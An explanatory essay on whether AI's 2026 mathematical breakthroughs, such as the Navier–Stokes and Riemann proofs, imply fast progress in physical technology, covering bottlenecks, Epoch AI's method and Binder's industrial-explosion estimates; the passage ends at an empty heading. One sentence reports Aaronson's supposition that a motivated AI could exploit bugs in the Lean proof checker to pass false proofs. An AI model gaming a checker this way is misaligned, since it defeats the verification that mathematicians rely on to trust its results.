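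GDP is also a poor measure of any single technical achievement. A laboratory could have a working molecular factory for years before it visibly affected national output. The idea of weak links applies more directly to research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a survey of this literature, describes an argument by another economist, Benjamin Jones, that if some steps of research are hard to improve, they limit how much AI can help produce new ideas. For a new battery or drug, those steps probably include the physical tests.

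### Testing and adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread at about the pace of earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They restate their reasons in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. After an AI gains a new ability, companies still have to build products around it, organisations have to change how they work, and everyone has to deal with regulation.

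In a set of slides, Narayanan describes an early stage of this process, when about 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He estimates that this use raised labour productivity by less than one percentage point.

Slow adoption would delay the economic effects of a new machine, but it need not delay the first working example. Narayanan also argues that slow adoption slows down invention, which matters more here. He thinks AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. His example is self-driving cars, whose developers need experience on real roads to find out how the cars fail, but cannot responsibly put many on the road until they rarely fail. So the developers expand gradually and learn from each expansion. The same would apply to a new kind of reactor or vaccine. It applies much less to a machine that can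 fail safely in an empty building, because an AI could test hundreds of those to failure in a month if it had the parts.

### Changing the part that isn't thinking

Amdahl's law treats the physical part of a project as fixed, but an AI could redesign the project. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, one participant doubts anybody could be confident that there is no way to speed up or circumvent most of his bottlenecks. Amodei himself names several ways to do so.

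If better thinking also makes the physical part r times shorter, the formula becomes

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f)/r + f/s).

In the ten-year project with f = 0.7 and s = 1,000, the speed-up was 3.3. If the AI can also cut the three years of building and testing by a factor of ten, the speed-up rises to about 33, and the project takes less than four months. An overall speed-up of ten, like the one Amodei predicts for biology, would require cutting those three years to about one.

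Cuts of this size are plausible. A team might develop a hard-wearing coating in 12 rounds of month-long tests, with each round depending on the one before. Choosing better samples, or testing many more in each round, might reduce the 12 rounds to four. A more sensitive measurement might reveal wear after a week instead of a month. Together these changes would shorten a year of testing to four weeks.

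Some of the delay in laboratories also comes from thinking that people tend to count as lab work. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) describes AI agents that take on the analysis, annotation and coordination that can stretch research projects into years. This suggests that f is higher in laboratory science than it looks, although a partnership announcement isn't evidence that the agents save time.

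The reply therefore defeats any claim that a particular speed-up, such as 3.3, is a fixed limit, but it doesn't show that there is no limit. Ord makes a similar point about AI systems that improve their successors. Even an optimal reasoner would have to do experiments to gain knowledge, and each kind of improvement seems likely to take some minimum time. Redesigning the software around an AI model can take seconds, while developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest details on computer chips, takes decades. Ord thinks AI could shorten such times substantially but probably won't bring them close to zero.

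Biology sets how long human ageing takes. Amodei suggests that AI-driven medicine might double the human lifespan to about 150 years within his 5-to-10-year period, but he adds in a footnote that people might not know by then that it had. Testing a drug directly, by giving it to 60-year-olds and seeing whether they reach 150, would take 90 years. A lifetime study in rats is much quicker, since rats live for only two or three years, but it shows only what the drug does to rats.

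Amodei's main hope is for reliable biomarkers, measurements (of blood, for example) that indicate how far a person has aged. Researchers could immediately check whether a candidate marker predicts death by using stored samples from people who have since died. But those people never took any drug being tested, so the check would not show that a drug that improves the marker also lengthens life.

Clever trial design would help more. About one in twenty 80-year-olds dies each year. If the drug halved that rate, a trial with 500 80-year-olds in each group would probably detect the difference within two years. So a two-year trial could replace a 90-year one and show that the drug keeps old people alive longer. But it could not show that they would live to 150, because some form of decay that rarely kills anyone at 80 might kill nearly everyone by 120. To find out, somebody would have to wait until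 people taking the drug reached 120.

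## The view that each feat must be judged by its own requirements

In its July 2026 essay, Epoch AI recommends considering one technology at a time. It points out that a nuclear weapon is probably much harder to develop than an axe, whoever the developer is. Technologies also differ in how quickly they can be tested. Engineers can find out within minutes whether a new rocket engine works, but nobody can measure a drug's effect on ageing faster than people age. A single forecast for "physical technology" would have to average over things that have very little in common.

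### Epoch's three steps

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely. Epoch's example is a probe that can land in another star system, build copies of itself from local materials, and launch them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State some assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machinery they can control. We might assume, for instance, that each can replace a human remote worker and runs on a single H100, a chip common in data centres.
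3. Work out how much time, or which resources, such an AI would need for the job.

A proof that settles P versus NP would matter only in the second step, as evidence of how capable each AI worker is. It would not show how many such workers there are, what machinery they control, or how hard the technology is to build.

One of the three objections Epoch considers is that people have already done this work. Epoch replies that earlier work has mostly taken a different approach. Some of it estimates AI's effect on GDP, which might be a poor guide to when a particular technology will arrive. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the problem. It argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a decade even if medicine and high-energy physics did not advance, because progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields could be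 enough. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict a century of progress without knowing whether it would include a cure for cancer.

Another objection is that we can't model a superintelligence, any more than a chess beginner can predict a grandmaster's moves. Epoch suggests starting with a weaker case, a billion AIs that are each as good as the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. If they could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion much smarter AIs surely could too, even if we can't imagine how. But if the expert-level AIs would need 50 years, smarter ones might still find a route that nobody had thought of. Epoch replies that such a result would at least show which abilities people should be arguing about.

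The remaining objection is that the future is too uncertain for such estimates to be worth making. Epoch replies with cases where people worked out a technology decades in advance.

### Exploratory engineering

Exploratory engineering uses known physics to work out whether a technology that nobody can build yet is possible, and how it could be built. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, warn that these are very different questions. Showing that a machine is compatible with physics is much easier than estimating when or how anyone could build it.

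In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one first reached space. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at speed v, and burning the fuel reduces the rocket's mass from m₀ to m₁, its speed increases by

Δv = v × ln(m₀/m₁).

Escaping the Earth's gravity takes about 11.2 kilometres per second, ignoring air resistance and the speed lost to gravity during the climb. Burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen gives an exhaust speed of roughly 4.4 kilometres per second, so about 13 tonnes on the launch pad can send one tonne away from the Earth (m₀/m₁ ≈ 13). Gunpowder gives an exhaust speed of roughly one kilometre per second, so sending one tonne would take about 73,000 tonnes on the pad. Tsiolkovsky could therefore tell that liquid fuel was promising and gunpowder hopeless before anyone had built a liquid-fuelled rocket, though not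 how to pump the fuel or stop the engine from melting.

Arthur C. Clarke proposed communication satellites in geostationary orbit about 19 years before the first one reached it. A satellite about 35,800 kilometres above the equator takes a day to circle the Earth, so it stays over the same place. It has a view of about 42% of the Earth's surface, so two would leave gaps, but three can relay radio, television and telephone calls almost everywhere. Clarke was right about the orbit but wrongly expected the satellites to be stations with crews living on board.

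Epoch admits that it selected these examples to make its point, and that the record might look much worse if we could see all the failed attempts. Armstrong and Sandberg, for example, describe two 1980 designs for self-replicating space machinery that nobody has built in the 46 years since: a NASA plan for a lunar factory and an interstellar probe by Robert Freitas. Freitas made very cautious assumptions, including a 500-tonne machine that takes 500 years to copy itself, but he also needed fusion power and basic AI. The lack of a working machine doesn't prove that either design was unsound, because exploratory engineers claim that something is possible and rarely say when it will happen. Such claims are hard to refute, which makes the engineers' record hard to score.

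A gap between current practice and the physical limit does not guarantee progress either. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gives titanium as an example in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (2026). Industry uses far more energy to make titanium than thermodynamics requires, yet every attempt to replace the current process has failed.

### An estimate for self-replicating probes

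Armstrong and Sandberg ask what it would take to send probes to every galaxy humans could ever reach. They assume that people will eventually be able to do deliberately anything that happens in nature, and to automate any task they can perform. An acorn weighs about a gram and builds a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. With such examples in mind, they settle on a self-copying machine of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They use Freitas's 500 tonnes as an upper limit.

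The machine must carry a rocket to slow down when it arrives, and the relativistic rocket equation determines how heavy that rocket is. Launchers near the Sun would provide the initial speed. Armstrong and Sandberg add spare probes, since hitting a speck of dust could destroy one.

| Rocket for slowing down | Speed, as share of light speed | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Launch time with a 30-gram machine | Launch time with a 500-tonne machine |
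|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 940 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The launch time is how long a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun would take to supply the energy for the launches if all its power went to the launchers. With the fusion rocket, launching 1.52 billion probes at about 9 × 10²⁰ joules each takes 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second. If the collectors turn a third of this into usable power and the launchers lose half of that, the launches take about 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

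If the machine has a mass of 500 tonnes, the six hours become 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg consider even that insignificant on a cosmic scale, but it would matter a great deal for what an AI could do this century.

Building the collectors takes longer than launching the probes. Armstrong and Sandberg would dismantle Mercury for the material, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. They assume that a tenth of the available energy goes into lifting material off the planet, which takes about nine million joules per kilogram. They also assume that half the material is usable, and that turning it into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years. The new collectors then power more mining. On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, with most of the planet removed in the last four years.

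A rough calculation with the same inputs shows why it goes so fast. In five years, one square kilometre of collectors can lift enough material for about 670 more. Six such rounds, or 30 years, are enough to grow from one square kilometre to the 4 × 10¹⁶ needed to surround the Sun. Starting with a hundredth of the panels would add only about four years, because making up the difference takes less than one extra round. If processing took 20 years instead of five, the total would be roughly a century.

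Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate counts time only from when automatic mines, launchers and factories are already working on Mercury. They expect self-replicating machines and AI to become available within the next few millennia. An interview with Sandberg, MIRI's *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (2014), quotes the paper's condition that the result holds "given certain technological assumptions, such as improved automation". The estimate is therefore strong evidence that a civilisation with such machines could expand very quickly, but it doesn't cover how long an AI would take to develop them, which Epoch wants people to add.

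### An estimate for solar power

Binder is the only person Epoch could think of who had publicly done exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. He assumes that AI-controlled robots can do all the physical work and asks how quickly a solar power system could generate the energy needed to build another like it.

Today's solar panels last about 25 years and take about a year to generate the energy used to make them. Binder designs his to last one year, since an industry that doubles every few weeks has little use for a panel that lasts decades. His panel resembles the plastic sheeting that farmers lay over soil more than it resembles a normal panel. Each square metre weighs about 100 grams and generates about 40 watts on average, using two layers of light-absorbing crystal, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Robots would unroll it across the ground and staple it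 down.

With batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, the energy needed per watt of average output is:

| Part of the system | Energy to make it, in megajoules per watt |
|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 |
| Cables, converters and transmission line | 0.57 |
| Iron-air batteries | 0.17 |
| **Total** | **0.90** |

One watt supplies 86,400 joules a day, so the system takes 10.4 days to produce the 900,000 joules used to make it. If all of its output went into making more systems, and each started work immediately, capacity would double in about seven days.

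That calculation leaves out the factories. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, takes as much energy to build as there is in about 16 days of its output. This hardly matters if the cell runs for decades, but in a fast-growing industry most factories are new and have produced little. Binder finds that if capacity grows by a fraction g each day, the payback time is 10.4 + 154g days. The fastest possible growth rate is then the solution of

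g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1,

which is about 0.054, or 5.4% a day. Capacity doubles every 13 days at that rate. Allowing for the time it takes to build the factories and process the materials raises this to 16 days. If every step in the supply chain also lost up to twelve days to transport and waiting, capacity could still double in about a month.

Some of the inputs are weak. A catalyst in the batteries has to last a year, but researchers have demonstrated it only for hundreds of hours. Nobody yet makes the panels at scale, and Binder allows for decades of engineering progress. He also relies on Claude to size the factories and estimate their construction time. These problems probably don't change the answer from weeks to years. When he costs the factories at the capital intensity of today's economy, the doubling time before delays is 32 days instead of 13.

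More importantly, Binder calculates the fastest growth that the energy supply would permit, and does not show that anyone could make the robots and computer chips that quickly. He thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but considers it plausible that making robots, vehicles and chips would, because they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing.

### Doubling a whole economy

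To model the whole economy, Binder uses US government tables that record what each of about 400 industries bought from the others in 2017. He assumes that robots and computers replace the workers and that the economy reinvests everything it produces, then calculates how fast it could copy itself. His results appear in Parts 1, 2 and 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) summarises the argument.

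| What doubles | Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Physical output today | People do much of the work | A few decades |
| Energy production, starting from today's economy | Full automation, 2017 production methods | About 4 years, then about 2 |
| The whole economy, once it has shifted towards heavy industry | Full automation, 2017 production methods | About 1 year |
| The whole economy, after the same shift | Full automation, with existing or older methods that suit cheap robots | 4 to 8 months |
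| The solar power system alone | Full automation, a new design, no shortage of robots or chips | 16 days |

The first doubling of today's economy is slow because the industries that make machines are only a small part of it. They have to expand before they can equip the rest of the economy.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) reaches similar figures by cruder methods. American manufacturers produce about half the value of their equipment each year, which suggests that fully automated factories might double in two years. Better planning by AI could reduce that to about one year, although an appendix puts the doubling time at a few years. Before capable robots arrive, AI could direct human workers. Forethought guesses that better workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and more people doing manual jobs would double it again, for a roughly tenfold gain.

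Forethought also thinks that the number of robots could eventually double in days or weeks, partly because rat populations can double in six weeks and fruit fly populations in days. Epoch considers such comparisons weak evidence. Rats can reproduce as long as they have food, but building a robot requires chips, motors and a power supply, so Binder's estimates from real supply chains deserve more weight.

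Full automation of physical work accounts for most of the difference between these figures and ordinary growth. It cuts the doubling time of the whole economy from a few decades to about a year, without any new technology. Choosing production methods to suit cheap robots only about halves that time. The 16-day figure comes from considering a single industry and assuming its product is radically lighter. In a survey of economic models, Trammell and Korinek also find that machines able to reproduce themselves would raise growth dramatically, but that automating research alone may not.

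Binder argues that any AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, because remote jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering demand spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. This argument is reasonable for an AI that can do every remote job, but it doesn't apply when all we know about an AI is that it settled P versus NP, because such an AI might have none of those skills.

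He also responds to Jones and Tonetti's worry about weak links. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could switch to it, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. But this assumes that they could learn the remaining task, which is reasonable for carrying boxes and much less so for adjusting the machines in a chip factory.

One objection to Binder's series is that it shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely one is. It comes from the person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum. The objection is fair, and it applies to all exploratory engineering.

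### Supply limits in 2026

Anyone who tried to start such an expansion now would have to wait several years for turbines and transformers, which power grids need in large numbers. Binder acknowledges these order backlogs but leaves them out of his model because they reflect how many customers are waiting, not how long a transformer takes to make. That is sensible for an economy that has already built more transformer factories, but it makes his figures a poor guide to the first few years.

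Construction is slow too. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which Binder treats as close to the best current practice. Most factories take one to two years, and specialised equipment can take more than a year to arrive. He assumes robots working day and night could finish the buildings in three to six months, and he leaves out the time regulators take.

Readers of Part 1 were more worried about chips. One thought that cutting-edge chip production might be the main bottleneck, and another cited computer memory as an example of what happens when demand suddenly exceeds supply. Binder replied that chips make up too small a share of the equipment for this to matter much, though he had not looked into it in detail. Someone also suggested that ordinary chips might be easy to scale up even if the machines that print the most advanced ones are not. Nobody in the exchange offered an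 estimate that would settle the question.

These limits matter most for feats that need a lot of industry, such as surrounding the Sun with collectors. An AI building a single suitcase-sized molecular factory might need only one good laboratory, and could pay to get equipment sooner. Industrial doubling times would then hardly matter, and progress would depend mainly on how many experiments it had to run.

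### Eight feats and their likely bottlenecks

Nobody has carried out Epoch's full procedure for most of the feats below, so the bottlenecks are judgements and not measurements.

| Feat | Likely bottleneck | What better thinking could change |
|---|---|---|
| Proving that P ≠ NP | Thinking | Everything |
| Finding the provably shortest route through a million places | Computation | A better algorithm could save most of the computing time |
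| Showing that a drug lengthens human life | Time, because patients have to age | Trials could be smaller and shorter, but not instant |
| Developing the next generation of chip-printing machines | Experiments, and know-how that people gain on real machines | Each experiment could teach more |
| Making robots that can do most manual jobs | Data about physical work | Robots could learn from less practice |
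| Doubling the world's electricity supply | Materials and equipment | Lighter designs and faster construction |
| Building a factory that assembles objects molecule by molecule | Experiments, unless existing data are enough | Possibly almost everything, but this is the most disputed case |
| Surrounding the Sun with collectors and launching probes | Self-replicating machinery, then time | The design of the first machines, more than the decades of construction |

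## What AI has proved in mathematics, and why mathematics yielded early

If thinking is the only bottleneck in finding a proof, better AI should affect mathematics before almost any other field. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems, is one measure of this. Its hardest part, Tier 4, had 50 problems when Epoch launched it in July 2025, and the best AI system at the time scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Astra then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to tell the best systems apart.

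The two scores come from slightly different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected set of 43 problems, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But errors can't explain most of the rise. If Tier 4's error rate was no higher than that of the other tiers, more than half of its original problems were sound, and the best system of 2025 failed nearly all of those too.

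Open problems are a harder test than FrontierMath problems, whose writers already know the answers. In May 2026 OpenAI shared an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August with ten more results. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten, but did not reveal how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas from other mathematicians without citing them properly. Combining other people's ideas to settle an old problem takes skill, but it is weaker evidence of originality.

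### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or whether the equations can break down, for instance by giving the fluid infinite speed after a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a case in which the equations break down. Physicists don't expect real water to behave this way, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026).

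NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of how the attempt began. On 1 September, staff heard a rumour that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems, so they set the model to work on all the open ones. About 10,000 AI agents (copies of the model that can carry out long tasks) spent 88 hours on Navier–Stokes. If all of them ran throughout, the total was 880,000 hours, equal to 440 years for a person working 2,000 hours a year. NPR estimates that the computation cost $6 million to $10 million. The agents produced a 166-page manuscript and a version in Lean.

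OpenAI's researchers helped by passing key ideas between teams of agents. One of them, Dan Roberts, told The New York Times that they had acted like a bumble bee carrying pollen. Mathematicians were also close to a solution. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been extending a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). They were also using AI tools. Martin Hairer of EPFL told NPR that everyone had expected this Millennium problem to be the next to fall. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI knew more about his approach than it admitted, but OpenAI denies having seen any of the pair's work.

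Even the rumour was useful, since OpenAI could infer from it that the problem was probably within reach of current methods. The proof is good evidence that AI can quickly finish a hard problem that people have brought close to a solution. It is weaker evidence about P versus NP, because experts disagree about whether anyone is close to solving it.

OpenAI's effort also included P versus NP, one of the open Millennium problems. The company used about 300 billion tokens (short units of text) in total, about 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes and the rest on the other problems, but it announced no solution to any other Millennium problem. The system that solved Navier–Stokes could not solve every problem it was given, though a few days of failure don't show that P versus NP is out of reach.

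The Lean code compiles, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that mathematicians seemed to agree the proof was correct. They still have less confidence in it than in the later Riemann proof, according to a BBC report from early December, which Globes summarised in *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*.

### The October release

OpenAI used far less computation per problem for its next results. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, which it sorted into 372 families of related results. They came from a test in which it gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI also said that most results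 came from one prompt to one agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) published the fullest early audit, *On mass-produced math*, four days later. They very roughly estimated the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

| | Share of the 372 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI claims a full solution | 63% | 234 |
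| OpenAI claims special cases only | 27% | 100 |
| Complete Lean certificate | 42% | 156 |
| Repaired by 10 October | 4% | 14 |
| Withdrawn by 10 October | 1% | 3 |

Even for the results with certificates, nobody had confirmed by the time of the audit that the formal statements matched the original problems. Some of the proofs also depend on others from the same release. The proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions relies on two new results that nobody had confirmed, so an error in either could invalidate the proof.

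Most of the 4,000 problems led to nothing that OpenAI published. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but the model's success rate could be higher or lower. Chip.pl's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026) explains that OpenAI's staff picked the results they thought most significant, so the model may have solved others that they left out. However, more than a third of the 372 are not full solutions. Leech and colleagues compare the 9% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. Even at 45%, the model would have failed on more than 2,000 of the problems in October.

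### The Riemann hypothesis proof

The most important of the October results concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The zeta function takes complex numbers as input, and the points where it equals zero determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The hypothesis is that all these zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2. If the hypothesis is true, a standard formula predicts the number of primes below x with an error of roughly √x.

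OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which limits the error to roughly x^(7/8). There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and under the October result the formula could be off by around 10²¹, or about one prime in 18. The full hypothesis would reduce the possible error to a few trillion. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width. The proof took more than OpenAI's standard procedure, and people edited the write-up to make it readable.

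Anthropic's Claude had also tried and failed to prove the full hypothesis in August. According to Anthropic, the attempt produced a smaller new result. On 20 November Alpöge announced a complete proof, which he had found with an unreleased version of Claude. He had worked on it for six weeks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. Some forecasters had expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035.

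Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge started from a method Sergei Stepanov had used in 1969 to prove an analogous result in an easier setting. The method depends on a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced that technique with a series of transformations, and Claude determined how long the series had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he is not yet an expert in them. So a very strong mathematician chose the direction, and the AI did much of the hardest reasoning. The cost is not public, but Globes cites estimates that AI companies are spending tens of millions of dollars on computation for problems of this kind.

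Nobody outside Alpöge's circle had confirmed the proof when he announced it, but that changed within a day. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in it after four checks:

1. **The statement is right.** A formal version of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, and experts had vetted it.
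2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran the 17 million lines and got the same output.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several checking programs accepted it, including some that outside contributors had written in other programming languages.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT also published a log of his own checks. He found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The checks also cover a generalised version of the hypothesis, for a family of functions related to zeta.

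Some doubt remains because Lean has had bugs that let people prove 0 = 1. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such flaws, but he saw no sign that this had happened. He noted that mathematicians had retracted several AI results without a Lean certificate but none with one. The Lean and Mathlib communities also used two checkers that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, assuming set theory is sound. The remaining risk of error therefore seems very small.

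The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded a prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, the institute called the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" and said it expected reaching human understanding to be arduous.

### Why mathematics came early

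*Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) recounts that the first AI program, Logic Theorist, could prove 38 theorems from a famous logic textbook in 1956. Yet Leech and colleagues recall that only five years ago AI systems struggled with primary-school word problems. The features that make mathematics suitable for AI were always there, so they cannot explain why the breakthrough came in 2026, but they may explain why AI advanced faster in mathematics than in most other fields once models could follow a long argument.

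A mathematical problem has a precise statement. The Lean statement of the October result on the zeta function is nine lines long. Attempting a proof requires only computation, and a machine can check whether the attempt succeeded.

Together these features make mathematics well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training adjusts the model to do more of what earned good marks. This kind of training is difficult in fields such as creative writing or ethics, The New York Times explains, because nobody can define a right answer objectively. In mathematics, a laboratory can run it day and night without a human marker. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) described a prover trained this way to solve school competition problems in Lean. By July 2025, a system from the start-up Harmonic had reached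 gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad using Lean, according to Lean's timeline.

Fast checking also makes large searches worthwhile. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, 3,000 attempts give it a 95% chance of at least one success. A computer can quickly find a correct proof among the roughly 3,000 wrong ones, but an expert who needed a week to check each attempt would take 58 years to check them all. OpenAI met this difficulty in February 2026, when it tried ten research problems set by mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

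Long proofs depend even more on checking. If each line of a 17-million-line proof has a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, and nobody catches the errors, the chance that the whole proof is error-free is about one in 24 million. With a checker, the AI can find and repair each error before going on.

The evidence that easy checking caused the rapid progress is indirect. A direct test would compare two otherwise identical models, one trained with automatic marking and one without. Some discoveries also did not depend on Lean. OpenAI's model formalised the August results only after finding the arguments, according to an announcement quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, and more than half of the October families had no complete certificate when they appeared. Better general reasoning probably accounts for part of the progress, and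 that part could carry over to engineering.

### Why batteries and drugs are different

Suppose a laboratory wanted to train an AI to invent batteries in the way that it trains one to prove theorems.

An AI designing a battery would first need a precise goal, such as a cell that stores twice as much energy per kilogram as today's and survives a thousand charge cycles. But a cell could meet both requirements and still catch fire when crushed, fail in winter, or need a metal that nobody can supply in quantity. Engineers can add requirements as they discover them, but they discover many of them from batteries that fail.

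Each attempt then takes materials, equipment and someone to make the cell. Testing it takes even longer, 83 days for the thousand cycles. The AI can't learn from a round of tests until it ends, however many cells the laboratory tests at once, so a thousand successive rounds would take about 228 years.

Stopping each test after 50 cycles would cut a thousand rounds to about 11 years, but the AI would then learn to make cells that look good after 50 cycles, including some that die after 300. With a proof checker, the AI doesn't have to trade accuracy for speed. An AI that had learned to reason well elsewhere might need far fewer rounds, as Yudkowsky would argue, but it could not have learned that skill from testing batteries nearly as fast as it learned mathematics.

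A drug is harder to check, because the test can give the wrong answer. Patients get better or worse for many reasons, so a typical trial accepts a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will appear to work. If three of 3,000 candidate drugs work, and trials detect a working drug 80% of the time, testing all of them would produce two or three real successes and about 75 false ones. A second round of trials would eliminate most of the false ones, but would take more patients and perhaps several more years. No ethics committee would approve human trials of 3,000 speculative drugs, so researchers first screen them on cells and animals, which are less reliable guides to what happens in people.

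The answer we calculated with Bayes' rule depended on how common it would be for an AI to be brilliant at proofs but unable to produce the machine. If laboratories can train AI on proofs in a way that they can't train it on machines, such AIs should be fairly common. A proof that settles P versus NP should then raise our estimate of an AI's engineering ability only modestly, unless we have other evidence that its skill carries over.

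Globes reports that Martin Bridson, the president of the Clay Institute, called mathematics the canary in the coal mine and expects AI to bring forward scientific breakthroughs that researchers had thought were decades away. He may be right. Gas affected canaries before it affected miners, and other sciences may similarly follow mathematics after a delay. But the comparison doesn't help us estimate the delay, which could be much longer for technologies that require waiting for cells to wear out or patients to recover.

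### Proofs that few people understand

Many mathematicians complain that they have learned very little from these proofs. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told NPR that extracting any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof had been very difficult. Buckmaster called it "a terribly written paper", though he was not a neutral reader and admitted that his own rushed version wasn't well written either. Maynard and 24 other Fields medallists signed a statement saying that AI companies and mathematicians had misaligned goals. Terence Tao of UCLA compared the AI's work to having machines lift your weights at the gym. He also warned, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), that mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas if a mere rumour can prompt a massive AI effort on their problem.

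The October papers were no easier to read. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent much of her career on a conjecture that OpenAI's model apparently proved. Her husband's blog post about the release, *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), quotes messages in which she said that nobody could read the paper without AI help. She had to ask Astra to piece together one of the main claims from remarks scattered throughout the text. But she thought there was a lot to learn from the paper.

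Aaronson wrote that mathematicians will be satisfied with the Riemann proof only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which will probably take years because people "move only at biological speeds". Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already circulated a draft that explains the methods, according to unwire.hk. Sutherland told Eisenstadt and Metz that he also expects years of study, including on how the proof can be applied (*Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*).

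Practical uses may have to wait for that understanding, and some results may have no applications. Leech and colleagues see no practical use for the October result on the zeta function. It removes the need for randomness in some algorithms, but the randomized versions are already fast. The Navier–Stokes equations have more obvious practical relevance because engineers use them every day. Buckmaster thinks deeper insight into them could lead to better models of turbulence and of the lift on aircraft wings, but knowing only that the equations break down in one exotic case does not improve those models.

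## What settling P versus NP would let anyone build

P versus NP is a question about algorithms, so settling it would help people build things only if it gave them an algorithm they could use. That depends on whether P equals NP and on how fast the algorithm is. By contrast, a better understanding of the Navier–Stokes equations could lead to better aircraft, because engineers already use those equations.

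### If P ≠ NP

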